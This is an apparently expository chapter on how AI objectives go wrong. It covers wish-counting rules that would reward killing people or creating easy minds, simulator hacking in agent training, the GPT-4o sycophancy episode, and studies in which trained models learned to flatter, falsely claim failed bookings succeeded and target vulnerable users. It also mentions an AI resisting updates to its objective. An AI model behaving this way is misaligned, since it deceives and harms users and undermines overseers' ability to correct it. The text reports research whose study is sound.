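Suppose the recogniser is perfect. It detects every real want, correctly classifies each as met or unmet, and never counts a mannequin as a person. The world contains ten people with five wishes each, and 25 of their 50 wishes are met. Five of the people are easy to please and have four wishes met each, for a total of 20. The other five are hard to please and have one wish met each, which accounts for the remaining 5.

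The AI can also build minimal minds whose only wish is to see a green light, which it can switch on at once. Here are three ways to score the results. The last has two versions because it matters what happens to the dead.

| What the AI does | Total wishes met | Share of all wishes met | Share among the original ten, leaving out the dead | Share among the original ten, counting the wishes of the dead as unmet |
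|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Meets ten more of the people's wishes | 35 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Adds a billion easy minds | 1,000,000,025 | over 99.99999% | 50% | 50% |
| Kills the five who are hard to please | 20 | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Kills all ten and adds a billion easy minds | 1,000,000,000 | 100% | nobody left to count | 0% |

If the AI's score is the total number of wishes met, creating eleven green-light minds raises it more than meeting ten more human wishes. Killing people would lower the total slightly if keeping them alive used no resources. But people need food and housing, and if the same resources could run another thousand of these minds, replacing the ten people would raise the total by 975.

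If the score is the share of wishes met, the AI could beat the 70% it would get honestly by building thirty-four minds that are easy to please. It could also reach 80% without building any, by killing the five people who are hard to please. It would have a mild reason to discourage ordinary births, because a baby who would grow up to have two wishes out of five met would lower the share from 50% to 49%.

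Counting only the original ten people's wishes removes the AI's reward for creating minds that are easy to satisfy. It also removes the reward for killing people who are hard to satisfy, but only if their wishes still count after they die. A designer who routinely deleted dead people's records from the database might change the objective without noticing.

### Is a new, satisfied wish a good thing?

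A defender of the total score could accept the result. The billion minds have real wishes and the AI meets them, so perhaps it has done a billion good things. This argument doesn't apply to mannequins, because they have no wishes.

Whether it is true depends on whether creating a wish and then satisfying it is a gain. Suppose the assistant gave Ruth a new wish, that the serial number on her kettle should end in a seven, which it already does. She now has one more satisfied wish, but it is hard to see what good this has done her. In *Practical Ethics*, the philosopher Peter Singer compares creating a preference to entering a debt in a ledger, and satisfying the preference only cancels that debt.

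Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, defends this idea under the name *antifrustrationism*, the view that, other things being equal, a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference. An encyclopedia article on the view, *Antifrustrationism*, quotes his summary: "we have obligations to make preferrers satisfied, but no obligations to make satisfied preferrers."

An antifrustrationist AI would minimise the number of unmet wishes. The example starts with 25, and adding a billion satisfied minds doesn't change that, so the AI has no reason to make them. But the result still depends on how the AI counts the wishes of the dead. Killing the five difficult people reduces the number to 5 if their wishes no longer count, and raises it to 30 if those wishes count as frustrated.

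The view also implies that an ordinary child makes the world slightly worse, apart from her effects on others. If a satisfied wish is only as good as no wish, and a frustrated wish is worse than a satisfied one, then a frustrated wish is worse than no wish. So if 99 of a child's 100 wishes are met, the 99 add nothing and the other one makes the world worse. Most parents would reject that conclusion, and many would say it counts against the whole approach.

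The difficulty also arises within a single life. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, examines theories on which a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she desires, and sets out four principles for adding up her desires. On three of them, creating and satisfying a new desire is good for her, so the kettle wish would count as a benefit. Hemmerich finds the fourth implausible for many reasons. Measuring pleasure instead of wishes doesn't avoid the problem. *Conditional interests asymmetries and EA priorities* notes that classical utilitarianism can rank creating and satisfying new interests above satisfying the ones people actually have.

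In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider more realistic versions of the green-light minds. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being from a given amount of resources than a human can. A digital mind could qualify by having preferences that take few resources to satisfy. They warn that ignoring the interests of such minds could be a moral catastrophe, but that respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity. This makes it harder to choose a rule for whose wants count, because a designer who excludes digital minds to protect the ten people may be wronging those minds.

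### Why no counting rule gets everything right

A cleverer rule may not avoid all these results. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no rule can satisfy four reasonable-sounding conditions at once, and *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) applies his proof to AI objectives. The conditions concern welfare, which could be measured by how far people's wishes are met.

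- There is some population of very happy people that is at least as good as any population, however large, in which everyone's life is barely worth living.
- A world doesn't get worse if everyone in it becomes happier and extra people appear whose lives are worth living.
- For any well-off group, there is a larger badly-off group such that it would be at least as good if everyone in both groups had the same welfare, at any chosen level in between.
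- If two populations are the same size and each is perfectly equal, the happier one is better.

Suppose 100 is a very happy life, and 1, 2 and 3 are lives barely worth living. The happy population from the first condition has everyone at 100. Raising them to 101 and adding a crowd at 1 is no worse, by the second condition. If the crowd is big enough, putting everybody at 2 is at least as good as that, by the third. Raising everybody to 3 is then better, by the fourth. The huge population at 3 is therefore better than the original one at 100, which contradicts the first condition.

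Any rule violates at least one of the four conditions. Adding up welfare violates the first, since enough lives at 3 outweigh any number at 100. Averaging violates the second, because the crowd at 1 lowers the average. Counting only people on a list violates the fourth for everyone not on it, since a crowd of newcomers at 100 scores the same as an equal crowd at 3.

Even given the theorem, some rules are worse than others. A designer may well prefer a rule that doesn't cover newcomers to one that gets people killed.

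### A fixed list of people

Hibbard's own repair was a list. Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, published in the same year as his admission, has the AI maximise

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D} f(u_d)$$

Here $D$ is the set of people alive when the AI starts to act, and $|D|$ is their number. The AI has a model of each person as she is at that time. The model explores an interactive simulation of a possible future and rates it from 0 to 1, and this rating is $u_d$. The function $f$ rises more slowly at higher ratings, so helping dissatisfied people counts for more. If $f$ is the square root, for example, raising someone from 0.04 to 0.09 adds 0.1, while raising someone from 0.81 to 0.86 adds less than 0.03.

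Because $D$ is fixed, the AI gains nothing by creating people who are easier to please. It also gains nothing by making present people easier to please, because they do the rating as they are now, although the last section showed that early wants can also trap a person. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard keeps people on the list after they die, with a score of 0, because removing them could give the AI a reason to cause the deaths of people who give low ratings. He also considers scoring the AI by its least satisfied person, an idea drawn from the philosopher John Rawls. But if that person died and stayed on the list at 0, the AI could not raise its score by helping anyone else. If she were removed instead, her death might raise the score. This is one reason he prefers the average.

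This is a good fix for the problem of manufactured people, whether or not satisfying a new wish is a gain. Its weakness is that newcomers' interests affect the score only if somebody on the list cares about them. If the AI found a use for a billion miserable minds and nobody on the list objected, the misery of those minds would not lower the score. Children already on the list are better protected, because Hibbard would use models of their parents or guardians to answer for them.

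Hibbard accepts that the list can't stay closed forever, and suggests that its current members decide by consensus who else counts as human. But if they admitted the green-light minds, the original ten would supply only a hundred-millionth of the score, and would be ten of the billion members deciding on the next newcomers. Anyone who could make minds easily would have a reason to make many of them before each update. The AI itself might try to prevent the updates because, like the value-learning agents in the last section, it acts on its current score.

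Hibbard expects people's values to change as they become richer and better educated, and thinks it would be a catastrophe to have AI run the world according to their old ones. His design therefore also relearns everyone's values periodically, but it can't tell from a list of names whether Ruth has grown wiser or somebody has turned her into a green-light mind who still answers to "Ruth". Asking the present Ruth in advance helps, because she would presumably give a very low rating to a future in which that happened. Her judgement of smaller changes is less reliable. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, calls it an interesting question how people would value futures in which their own values have changed. If Ruth explored a future in which she no longer wanted coffee, she would be rating the life of someone with different tastes, and the design doesn't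 specify whether she should rate it lower because it has no coffee.

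## Do AI systems do better with simulated users than with real ones?

Developers already train and test assistants with *simulated users*, which are language models that play the part of the person. In one 2026 study, a customer-service agent completed 63.6% of its tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Simulated users aren't always easier, though, as another study from that year found that tests with them overestimated performance with real people in some cases and underestimated it in others.

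### Why developers use them

A chatbot that answers one question at a time can learn from a fixed list of questions. But if Ruth asks her assistant to send back a kettle, it may have to ask which kettle, and her reply will depend on how it asks. Training the assistant therefore requires someone to play Ruth, and people are slow and expensive. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-service agent on 64 tasks at a time, with eight attempts at each, for 1,000 steps, which makes 512,000 conversations of up to 50 turns each.

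*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Simia, in which one language model simulates the user, the agent and the agent's surroundings. Simia turned a handful of examples into more than 90,000 artificial steps.

A simulated user can also supply the score, by filling in a satisfaction survey after the conversation. Write $\hat P$ for the simulator, which gives a probability to everything the user might say next, and $\hat U$ for the simulated rating. The assistant's objective is then:

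$$\text{choose } \pi \text{ to maximise } \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat P}[\hat U]$$

The objective already left out Ruth's utility, and now a simulator replaces her side of the conversation. The assistant can score well because it serves the user well, but also because the simulator makes easier requests than Ruth would or gives higher ratings for the same answers.

### Returning an air purifier

Many researchers test agents on τ-bench (tau-bench), a set of 165 customer-service tasks for an airline and a retailer. In each task, a language model plays a customer, based on a description of the customer and what they want, and chats with the agent. The agent can look up and change the company's records, subject to the company's rules. Afterwards a program, not the simulated customer, determines the official score by comparing the database with the expected result. The agent fails if they differ.

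In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the same descriptions to real people and asked them to play the customers. In one task, a customer called Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier that doesn't work very well. The agent asked for a name and ZIP code, and for the order number if the customer had it. The person playing Johnson gave only the name and ZIP code, and tried a user ID after the agent's lookup failed. When the agent later asked which order it was, the person wrote "I am not sure". The exchange took the person eight turns.

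The language model GPT-4o played the same customer in three messages. It gave the name and ZIP code in a complete sentence and explained that it didn't remember the order number. The agent found the order immediately. GPT-4o then confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in one message and thanked the agent. Some of the difference may be luck, since the person and GPT-4o gave the same name and ZIP code, but the lookup failed only for the person.

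In an airline task, the agent found the wrong booking. The human user answered "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, as the simulated user, apologised, said it wasn't sure which booking was right, and told the agent to add three bags to a booking the agent had just described as a different trip. A user who gives in after one message is ideal for an assistant scored on satisfied requests.

### How closely simulators resemble people

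Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States and collected three conversations with people for each of the 165 tasks. They had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2. To compare the models with the people, they built the *User-Sim Index*, the average of six scores from 0 to 100.

Four of the scores cover behaviour: how users write, how they hand out information, how they ask for and give clarification, and how they react when something goes wrong. Each combines several measured habits. If a simulator shows a habit at rate $M$ and people show it at rate $H$, the score for that habit is

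$$100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

which is 100 when the rates are equal. For example, 29.0% of people's messages were three words or shorter, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives $100\times 2/30\approx 7$. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives 48.

The fifth score measures how closely the simulator's survey ratings match people's. The last measures whether the agent succeeds about as often with the simulator as with people, on tasks of similar difficulty. Here are the scores for two of the simulators, and for people compared with other people.

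| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Survey ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| Agent's success | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31. In general, the simulators wrote long, uniformly polite messages and gave most of their information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to suggest another approach, while people were more likely to complain. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. (The researchers counted these reactions by matching words across all messages, without checking that a mistake had just happened.)

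When most of the general-purpose models played the user, the agent succeeded more often than it did with people, where its success rate was 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" because the simulators remove the vagueness and impatience that make customer service difficult. The people in the study may also have been easier to serve than ordinary customers, because a language model screened the sessions and the researchers kept only those in which the participant had played the part well enough.

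Four of the simulators were models that other researchers had specially trained to imitate users or sound human, and the agent did worse with all four than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions, which seems right, since none of the four scored above 67.2 on the index. A simulator that loses track of its instructions can be harder to help without being more realistic.

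The index is also a poor guide to how much a simulator inflates success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote very little like a person, yet the agent's success with it matched its success with people as closely as one group of people matched another. GPT-5.1 scored much higher on the index, at 73.5, but only 82.8 on how closely the agent's success matched its success with people. Developers predicting how often an agent will succeed with real customers should check that second score separately.

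### Would a more capable model help?

More capable language models don't always imitate people better. Zhou and colleagues compared models' scores on the index with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Among OpenAI's GPT models, the higher-rated ones were also better simulators, but in the other families greater capability didn't reliably help. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while Claude Opus 4 scored below the small, older Claude 3 Haiku.

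This makes sense if training a model to be a good assistant also teaches it habits that customers rarely have, such as answering fully and staying courteous. Asking the model to drop those habits doesn't necessarily work. Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and get frustrated after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the messages showed no more emotion than before. The model's index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

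### Kind about the service, strict about the result

Both the people and the simulators filled in a survey after each conversation. GPT-5.1, whose ratings were fairly typical, rated the agent 1.11 points higher than people did for how human it seemed, on a scale with a range of 2. Its ratings for willingness to use the agent again were also 0.83 points higher, on a scale with a range of 4. But it was slightly less likely than people to judge that the agent had completed the task. An assistant trained on the first two ratings could score well even if real customers found its manner robotic.

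The database check's scores also differed from people's judgements. When it scored the agent 0, people still thought the agent had succeeded 70.6% of the time. When it scored the agent 1, people reported failure or only partial success 33% of the time. Zhou and colleagues point out that a task can have more than one acceptable solution, and that the check can't distinguish finishing a task from correctly refusing a request. But people can also misjudge the result, because they can't see the database. A customer may leave happy because the agent told her about a refund it never made.

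### Are simulated users simply easier?

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, also tested τ-bench with real people, whom they recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first measured how much results depend on the choice of simulator. With GPT-4o as the agent and the same 115 retail tasks, success ranged from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A company could therefore raise its agent's score by nearly 9 points just by changing the simulator. The newer model may have played an easier customer, or its training data may have included the tasks.

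The comparison with people used 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty. A task's level was the share of five attempts that succeeded when GPT-4o played both agent and customer, so the levels ran from 0% to 100% and averaged 50%. With the American participants, the average success rate fell slightly, to 45.2%, but the rates at two levels changed a lot, in opposite directions. If simulated customers were simply easier, the rate would have fallen at every level above zero.

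| Success with simulated customers | Success with Americans | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.8% | +30.8 |
| 60% | 39.0% | −21.0 |

The average error on these two levels is 25.9 points if we ignore the signs, but the positive and negative errors mostly cancel, leaving 4.9 points. An overall success rate can therefore look nearly right even when the simulator is badly wrong about which tasks are hard.

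Chance may explain part of the result on the hardest tasks. An agent that completes a task 30.8% of the time will fail it five times in a row about 16% of the time, so the agent may have been able to complete some of the tasks in the 0% level with a simulated customer. Chance is a weaker explanation for the drop at the 60% level. The same agent and simulator completed 67.8% of all the retail tasks, so a repeat test of tasks at that level would, if anything, have given a slightly higher rate. But each level contained only three tasks, so one unusual task could account for much of the difference.

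The agent's success also depended on who the customer was. Seshadri and colleagues compared white Americans who spoke Standard American English with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group, almost exactly its average with simulated users, and 39.4% with the second. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% versus 33.4%), although only 22 people that age spoke the vernacular. Differences between countries were small and not statistically significant.

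Simulated users are easier than real ones only in some cases. On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 did better with most ready-made language models as customers than with Americans. GPT-4o did no better on average with a customer simulated by GPT-4o than with speakers of Standard American English, but it did much better with the simulated customer than with speakers of African American Vernacular English. People also completed some tasks that looked impossible with the simulator.

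Both studies may also exaggerate how difficult real people are. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people, and decided who was to blame. With simulated customers, they blamed the agent for 48.9% of the failures and the customer for 40.0%. With real people, they blamed the agent for 24.5% and the customer for 62.2%. But these people were playing customers from written instructions, which they could misread or partly forget. A man returning his own air purifier may be vaguer or ruder than a study participant, but he knows what he wants to return, so he is less likely to ask for the wrong thing.

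Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers keep using simulated users to compare many agents cheaply, then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents still rank in the same order.

### Training against a simulated customer

Developers who use an unrealistic simulator only to test an agent get a misleading score. If they train the agent on it, the agent can adapt to the simulator's quirks. Zeng and colleagues call this "user-simulator hacking" and tested for it in an experiment.

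Two copies of an agent based on the language model Qwen-32B trained with simulated customers played by the model DeepSeek-V3.2. One copy's customer ran at *temperature* 0.1, which made it very predictable, and the other's ran at temperature 1. Temperature controls how varied a language model's output is. If the model gives a word probability $p$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ its probability is proportional to $p^{1/T}$. Suppose that at temperature 1, a customer opens with "Hi" 60% of the time and "Hello" 40% of the time. At temperature 0.1, the ratio between them rises from 1.5 to $1.5^{10}\approx 58$, so the customer says "Hi" about 98% of the time.

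The agent trained with the predictable customer learned faster and earned more reward throughout training. It also kept its high scores when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in tests on τ²-bench, an extended version of τ-bench. When GPT-4.1 played the customer instead, the agent's score on the retail tasks rose until about step 600 or 700 of training and then fell sharply, although nothing in its training reward indicated a problem. The agent trained with the more varied customer earned less reward in training, but its score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually passed the other agent's.

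The reward in this experiment came from the database, so the agent couldn't raise it by getting a good rating from the customer. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent learned phrasings that drew extra hints or more helpful replies from DeepSeek-V3.2. The curves are consistent with that explanation, but also with the possibility that the agent practised on such a narrow range of replies that it got worse at handling any others. In either case, a developer who watched only the training reward would have picked the wrong agent.

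The experiment also gives some reason for optimism, because changing the simulator's temperature made it varied enough to prevent the decline. In their main experiment, which used temperature 1, Zeng and colleagues raised the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter model on τ²-bench from 40.7% to 79.5%. However, DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing, so some of that gain could come from adapting to that particular simulator. Testing with GPT-4.1 as the customer is fairer because the agent hadn't encountered it in training, but GPT-4.1 is also a language model and may be as polite as DeepSeek. Finding out whether the agent had become better at customer service would require testing it with real customers.

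### Simulators that pass for people

Two groups have tried to make the simulators more realistic. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to imitate particular people, using their earlier messages. A larger model compared each imitation with what the person had written and rated, from 1 to 7, which was more likely to be real. More convincing imitations earned more reward, but only up to a rating of 5. Without that limit, the simulator had learned to write messages that the larger model rated as more likely to be real than the person's own.

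The researchers then asked 360 people to pick the real message from each pair. People picked the imitation 57% of the time when the messages came from chatbot conversations, and 50% of the time when they were Reddit comments. A perfect imitation would score 50%, because nobody could tell the two apart. So in the chatbot conversations, the simulator matched people's idea of a real user slightly better than real users did.

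A simulator can write like a person without making the requests that person would make. Wang and colleagues found that training a simulator to match the content of people's messages didn't necessarily make it harder to distinguish from a person. A simulator that had seen only a summary of someone's personality seemed about as human as one that had also seen that person's messages, but it was worse at reproducing their content. A mismatch in content isn't always a fault, since a person could have said many things at any point in a conversation.

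*Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary assistants playing a user stay on task but sound artificial. GPT-5.6-Sol, the most natural one tested, passed the paper's naturalness test in only 10.2% of conversations. Models trained on real users' messages sound natural but go off task or stop before they have asked for everything. Training rewards the paper's new simulator, UserLM-2.0, both for conveying what the user wants and for writing messages that a second program, the discriminator, mistakes for a real user's.

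With a fixed discriminator, the simulator maximised its naturalness reward within 75 training steps by sending fewer and much longer messages, which is not how people usually chat. It had exploited flaws in the discriminator, as an agent can exploit flaws in a simulated customer. The researchers then retrained the discriminator every 25 steps on the simulator's latest output. They count a conversation as valid if it ends properly, avoids basic errors such as copying out the instructions, conveys at least 80% of what the user wants, and passes as human with at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 met this fairly lenient standard in 46.2% of conversations, compared with 14.1% for the strongest earlier user simulator.

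### Sounding like Ruth and wanting what she wants

UserLM-2.0 is given the user's goal as an input, so it doesn't have to work out what the user wants. The researchers used a language model to extract a goal from each of thousands of real conversations, then trained the simulator to pursue such goals in a natural way. The simulated customers in τ-bench also get their wishes from a sheet of instructions. This is sensible for testing whether an agent can process a return, because the wish is simple enough for the sheet to state in full.

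Training with simulated users works less well for preferences that people haven't expressed. Suppose a developer trains a simulator on a year of Ruth's messages. The simulated Ruth asks for coffee at eight in Ruth's own words, forgets to mention the milk, and is curt with the assistant when the coffee is late. Nobody can tell her from the real Ruth. An assistant that trains with her will become very good at serving coffee at eight, and her ratings will be accurate, because the real Ruth would also have been pleased with the coffee.

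But the simulated Ruth never lies awake, and the year of messages doesn't show that the real Ruth would rather sleep through the night, because she has never said so. Even a perfect simulator, like Christiano's table of everything a person would do, wouldn't show which of those things are mistakes. The developer could add a line to the instructions saying that this user sleeps badly because of the coffee, and then check whether the assistant finds out. But the developer would first have to know that coffee is the cause, which Ruth herself hasn't noticed.

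## Do trained systems win approval by changing or exploiting people?

Trained systems win approval by pleasing people in ways that don't serve them. In experiments with simulated users, the systems have also learned to exploit the users who are easiest to please. There is much less evidence that trained systems change what people want, and most of it comes from simulations.

An assistant can earn the same thumbs-up by pleasing people, exploiting them or changing what they want. Suppose Ruth begins to suspect that coffee is keeping her awake, and the assistant pleases her by telling her not to worry about it. If it says this only to users who believe whatever it tells them, and gives everyone else sound advice, it is exploiting the users who believe it. If Ruth eventually wants reassurance more than sleep, the assistant has changed what she wants.

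### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, the company could see a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

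OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In a made-up example, an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If thumbs ratings count for 10% of the total, the honest reply wins by 7.6 to 6.3. If they count for 40%, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.4, even though nobody decided to reward flattery and the honest reply still scores higher on the main signal.

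The thumbs ratings may not be the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that removes only the ratings.

OpenAI's tests before the launch didn't catch the problem. The model did well on fixed sets of test prompts, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. A model that has learned to flatter users will tend to do well in a trial that measures whether they like it.

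OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with users who tire of flattery, as readers tire of clickbait, but it could make things worse with users who grow to like it, as Bob grew to like conspiracy theories.

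### How often chatbots take the user's side

Sycophancy extends beyond one bad update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models from about seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They measured the share of replies that endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, counting only replies that either endorsed it or declined to.

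On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher, which apparently means percentage points, since the paper charts it as a difference from the human figure. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the posters 51% of the time. When users described harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed 47% of them.

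The Reddit comparison is a little biased against the models. Cheng and colleagues selected posts that the forum had condemned, which guaranteed a human endorsement rate of zero. A second group of people would presumably have sided with some of the posters too. The researchers report that their findings hold with other baselines, including judgements from paid online workers.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed their behaviour or didn't. Those who got the endorsement rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the AI's replies 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In another experiment, telling people that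 an AI had written the reply lowered their opinion of it but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement.

These experiments compared the flattering AI with one that disapproved of what the person had done, so part of the 1.04 points may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people chat briefly with three unlabelled AIs, one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them, and then choose which to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the agreeable one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenger were more likely to say that it gave the most objective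 advice. In a separate test, people rated an agreeable AI well above a neutral one for emotional support but no better for information.

So 45.4% of people wanted something other than agreement. A company that released the most popular version would give them the agreeable one anyway.

### Learning whom to exploit

A system that can tell its users apart can treat them differently. Suppose that 980 of a chatbot's 1,000 users give a thumbs-up (1 point) for sound advice and a thumbs-down (−1) for encouragement to do something harmful, and the other 20 do the reverse. Giving everyone sound advice scores $980-20=960$, while giving everyone harmful encouragement scores −960. Giving the 980 sound advice and the 20 harmful encouragement scores 1,000, the maximum. The developer would see average satisfaction rise from 0.96 to 1.

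Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed early on, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, that training can produce this policy. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. It talked to a language model that played the user and supplied the ratings. The researchers trained the small model to produce more of what earned a thumbs-up and less of what earned a thumbs-down, then repeated the process with the new version.

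| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | Encourage the user to go ahead |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim that it had worked, talk the user out of the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good time after making the choice | Leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user toward it |
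| Politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues thought this was least realistic for therapy, so they made only a small share of therapy users reward harmful encouragement and had the rest reward good advice. The model learned to give harmful encouragement only to the vulnerable users, even when they made up 2% of the total. These users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model still learned to target them when the researchers removed that hint.

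The booking result is the closest of these to Ruth's soufflés. The model couldn't book the trip, so it sometimes got the user to stop asking, for example by questioning whether New York was a good idea given the weather. The model found this tactic by chance, without anyone writing it into the training, and the ratings reinforced it.

### Filtering out the bad examples

As one of two remedies, Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data.

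The other was to have a second language model read each conversation and veto the harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of the veto, including one that followed a written set of principles and one that used the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Vetoes often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, a veto stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then talked more users out of booking. A false claim is easy to spot in a transcript, but a discouraging remark about the weather looks like ordinary conversation, so the veto in effect selected for changing the user's request.

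In therapy and politics, the second model caught most of the harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that got past the veto.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect this behaviour. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and the difference disappeared when only 2% of the therapy users were vulnerable. Adding safety examples improved the scores without fixing the behaviour in therapy. General tests can easily miss this kind of failure because they contain few prompts from the users a model has learned to target.

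One could test models on real people instead. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) does this in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, using conversations about public policy, finance and health. Some of the participants' decisions have real stakes. The study separately measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques and whether people's beliefs and behaviour change. This is sensible because a clumsy manipulator and an honest adviser could have the same effect on people's decisions. But if a model manipulates only one user in fifty, the test can detect this only if the participants include enough such users and the model can recognise them.

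### Would real users reward it?

Williams and colleagues simulated the users in their experiments and set some of them up to reward harmful replies. The study therefore shows what training does if such users exist, but not how many there are. Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic. They didn't try the same training on real people, partly for ethical reasons, but they point to an experiment by Wen and colleagues from the same year. In that experiment, training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about whether factual and coding answers were right.

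Ratings from real users suggest that the assumption is plausible. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations in which an AI might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users gave these conversations a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were still above average where the AI seemed to have actually distorted beliefs, but well below average where it had distorted value judgements or actions.

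One explanation is that people know when they regret sending a letter but not when they have come to believe something false. If so, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can correct some harms, but only if the user discovers them while she is still rating the conversation. Ratings won't help with a user who doesn't learn that her flight wasn't booked until she reaches the airport.

### A recommender that moves its users

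*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), published two years before the paper about Bob, describes a simulation in which a recommender could change what people liked. At each step, the recommender showed a user several items, and she picked one according to the noisy-choice formula. Her tastes then shifted a little toward whatever would be most convenient, given what she expected to see next.

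The researchers had users with one kind of taste choose with $\beta=4$ and users with another kind choose with $\beta=1$. If one item is a unit better than another, the first group picks it 98% of the time and the second only 73%. A recommender can therefore get more engagement by moving people toward the tastes that make them more predictable.

One recommender learned to maximise engagement at the next choice, and another over the long run. A third was also trained for the long run, but the researchers scored it on all the columns below, weighted equally. The last column uses the tastes people would have developed if the recommendations had been random, which Carroll and colleagues treat as a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

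| Recommender | Score by users' tastes at the time | Score by their original tastes | Score by their tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long run, scored on all columns | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

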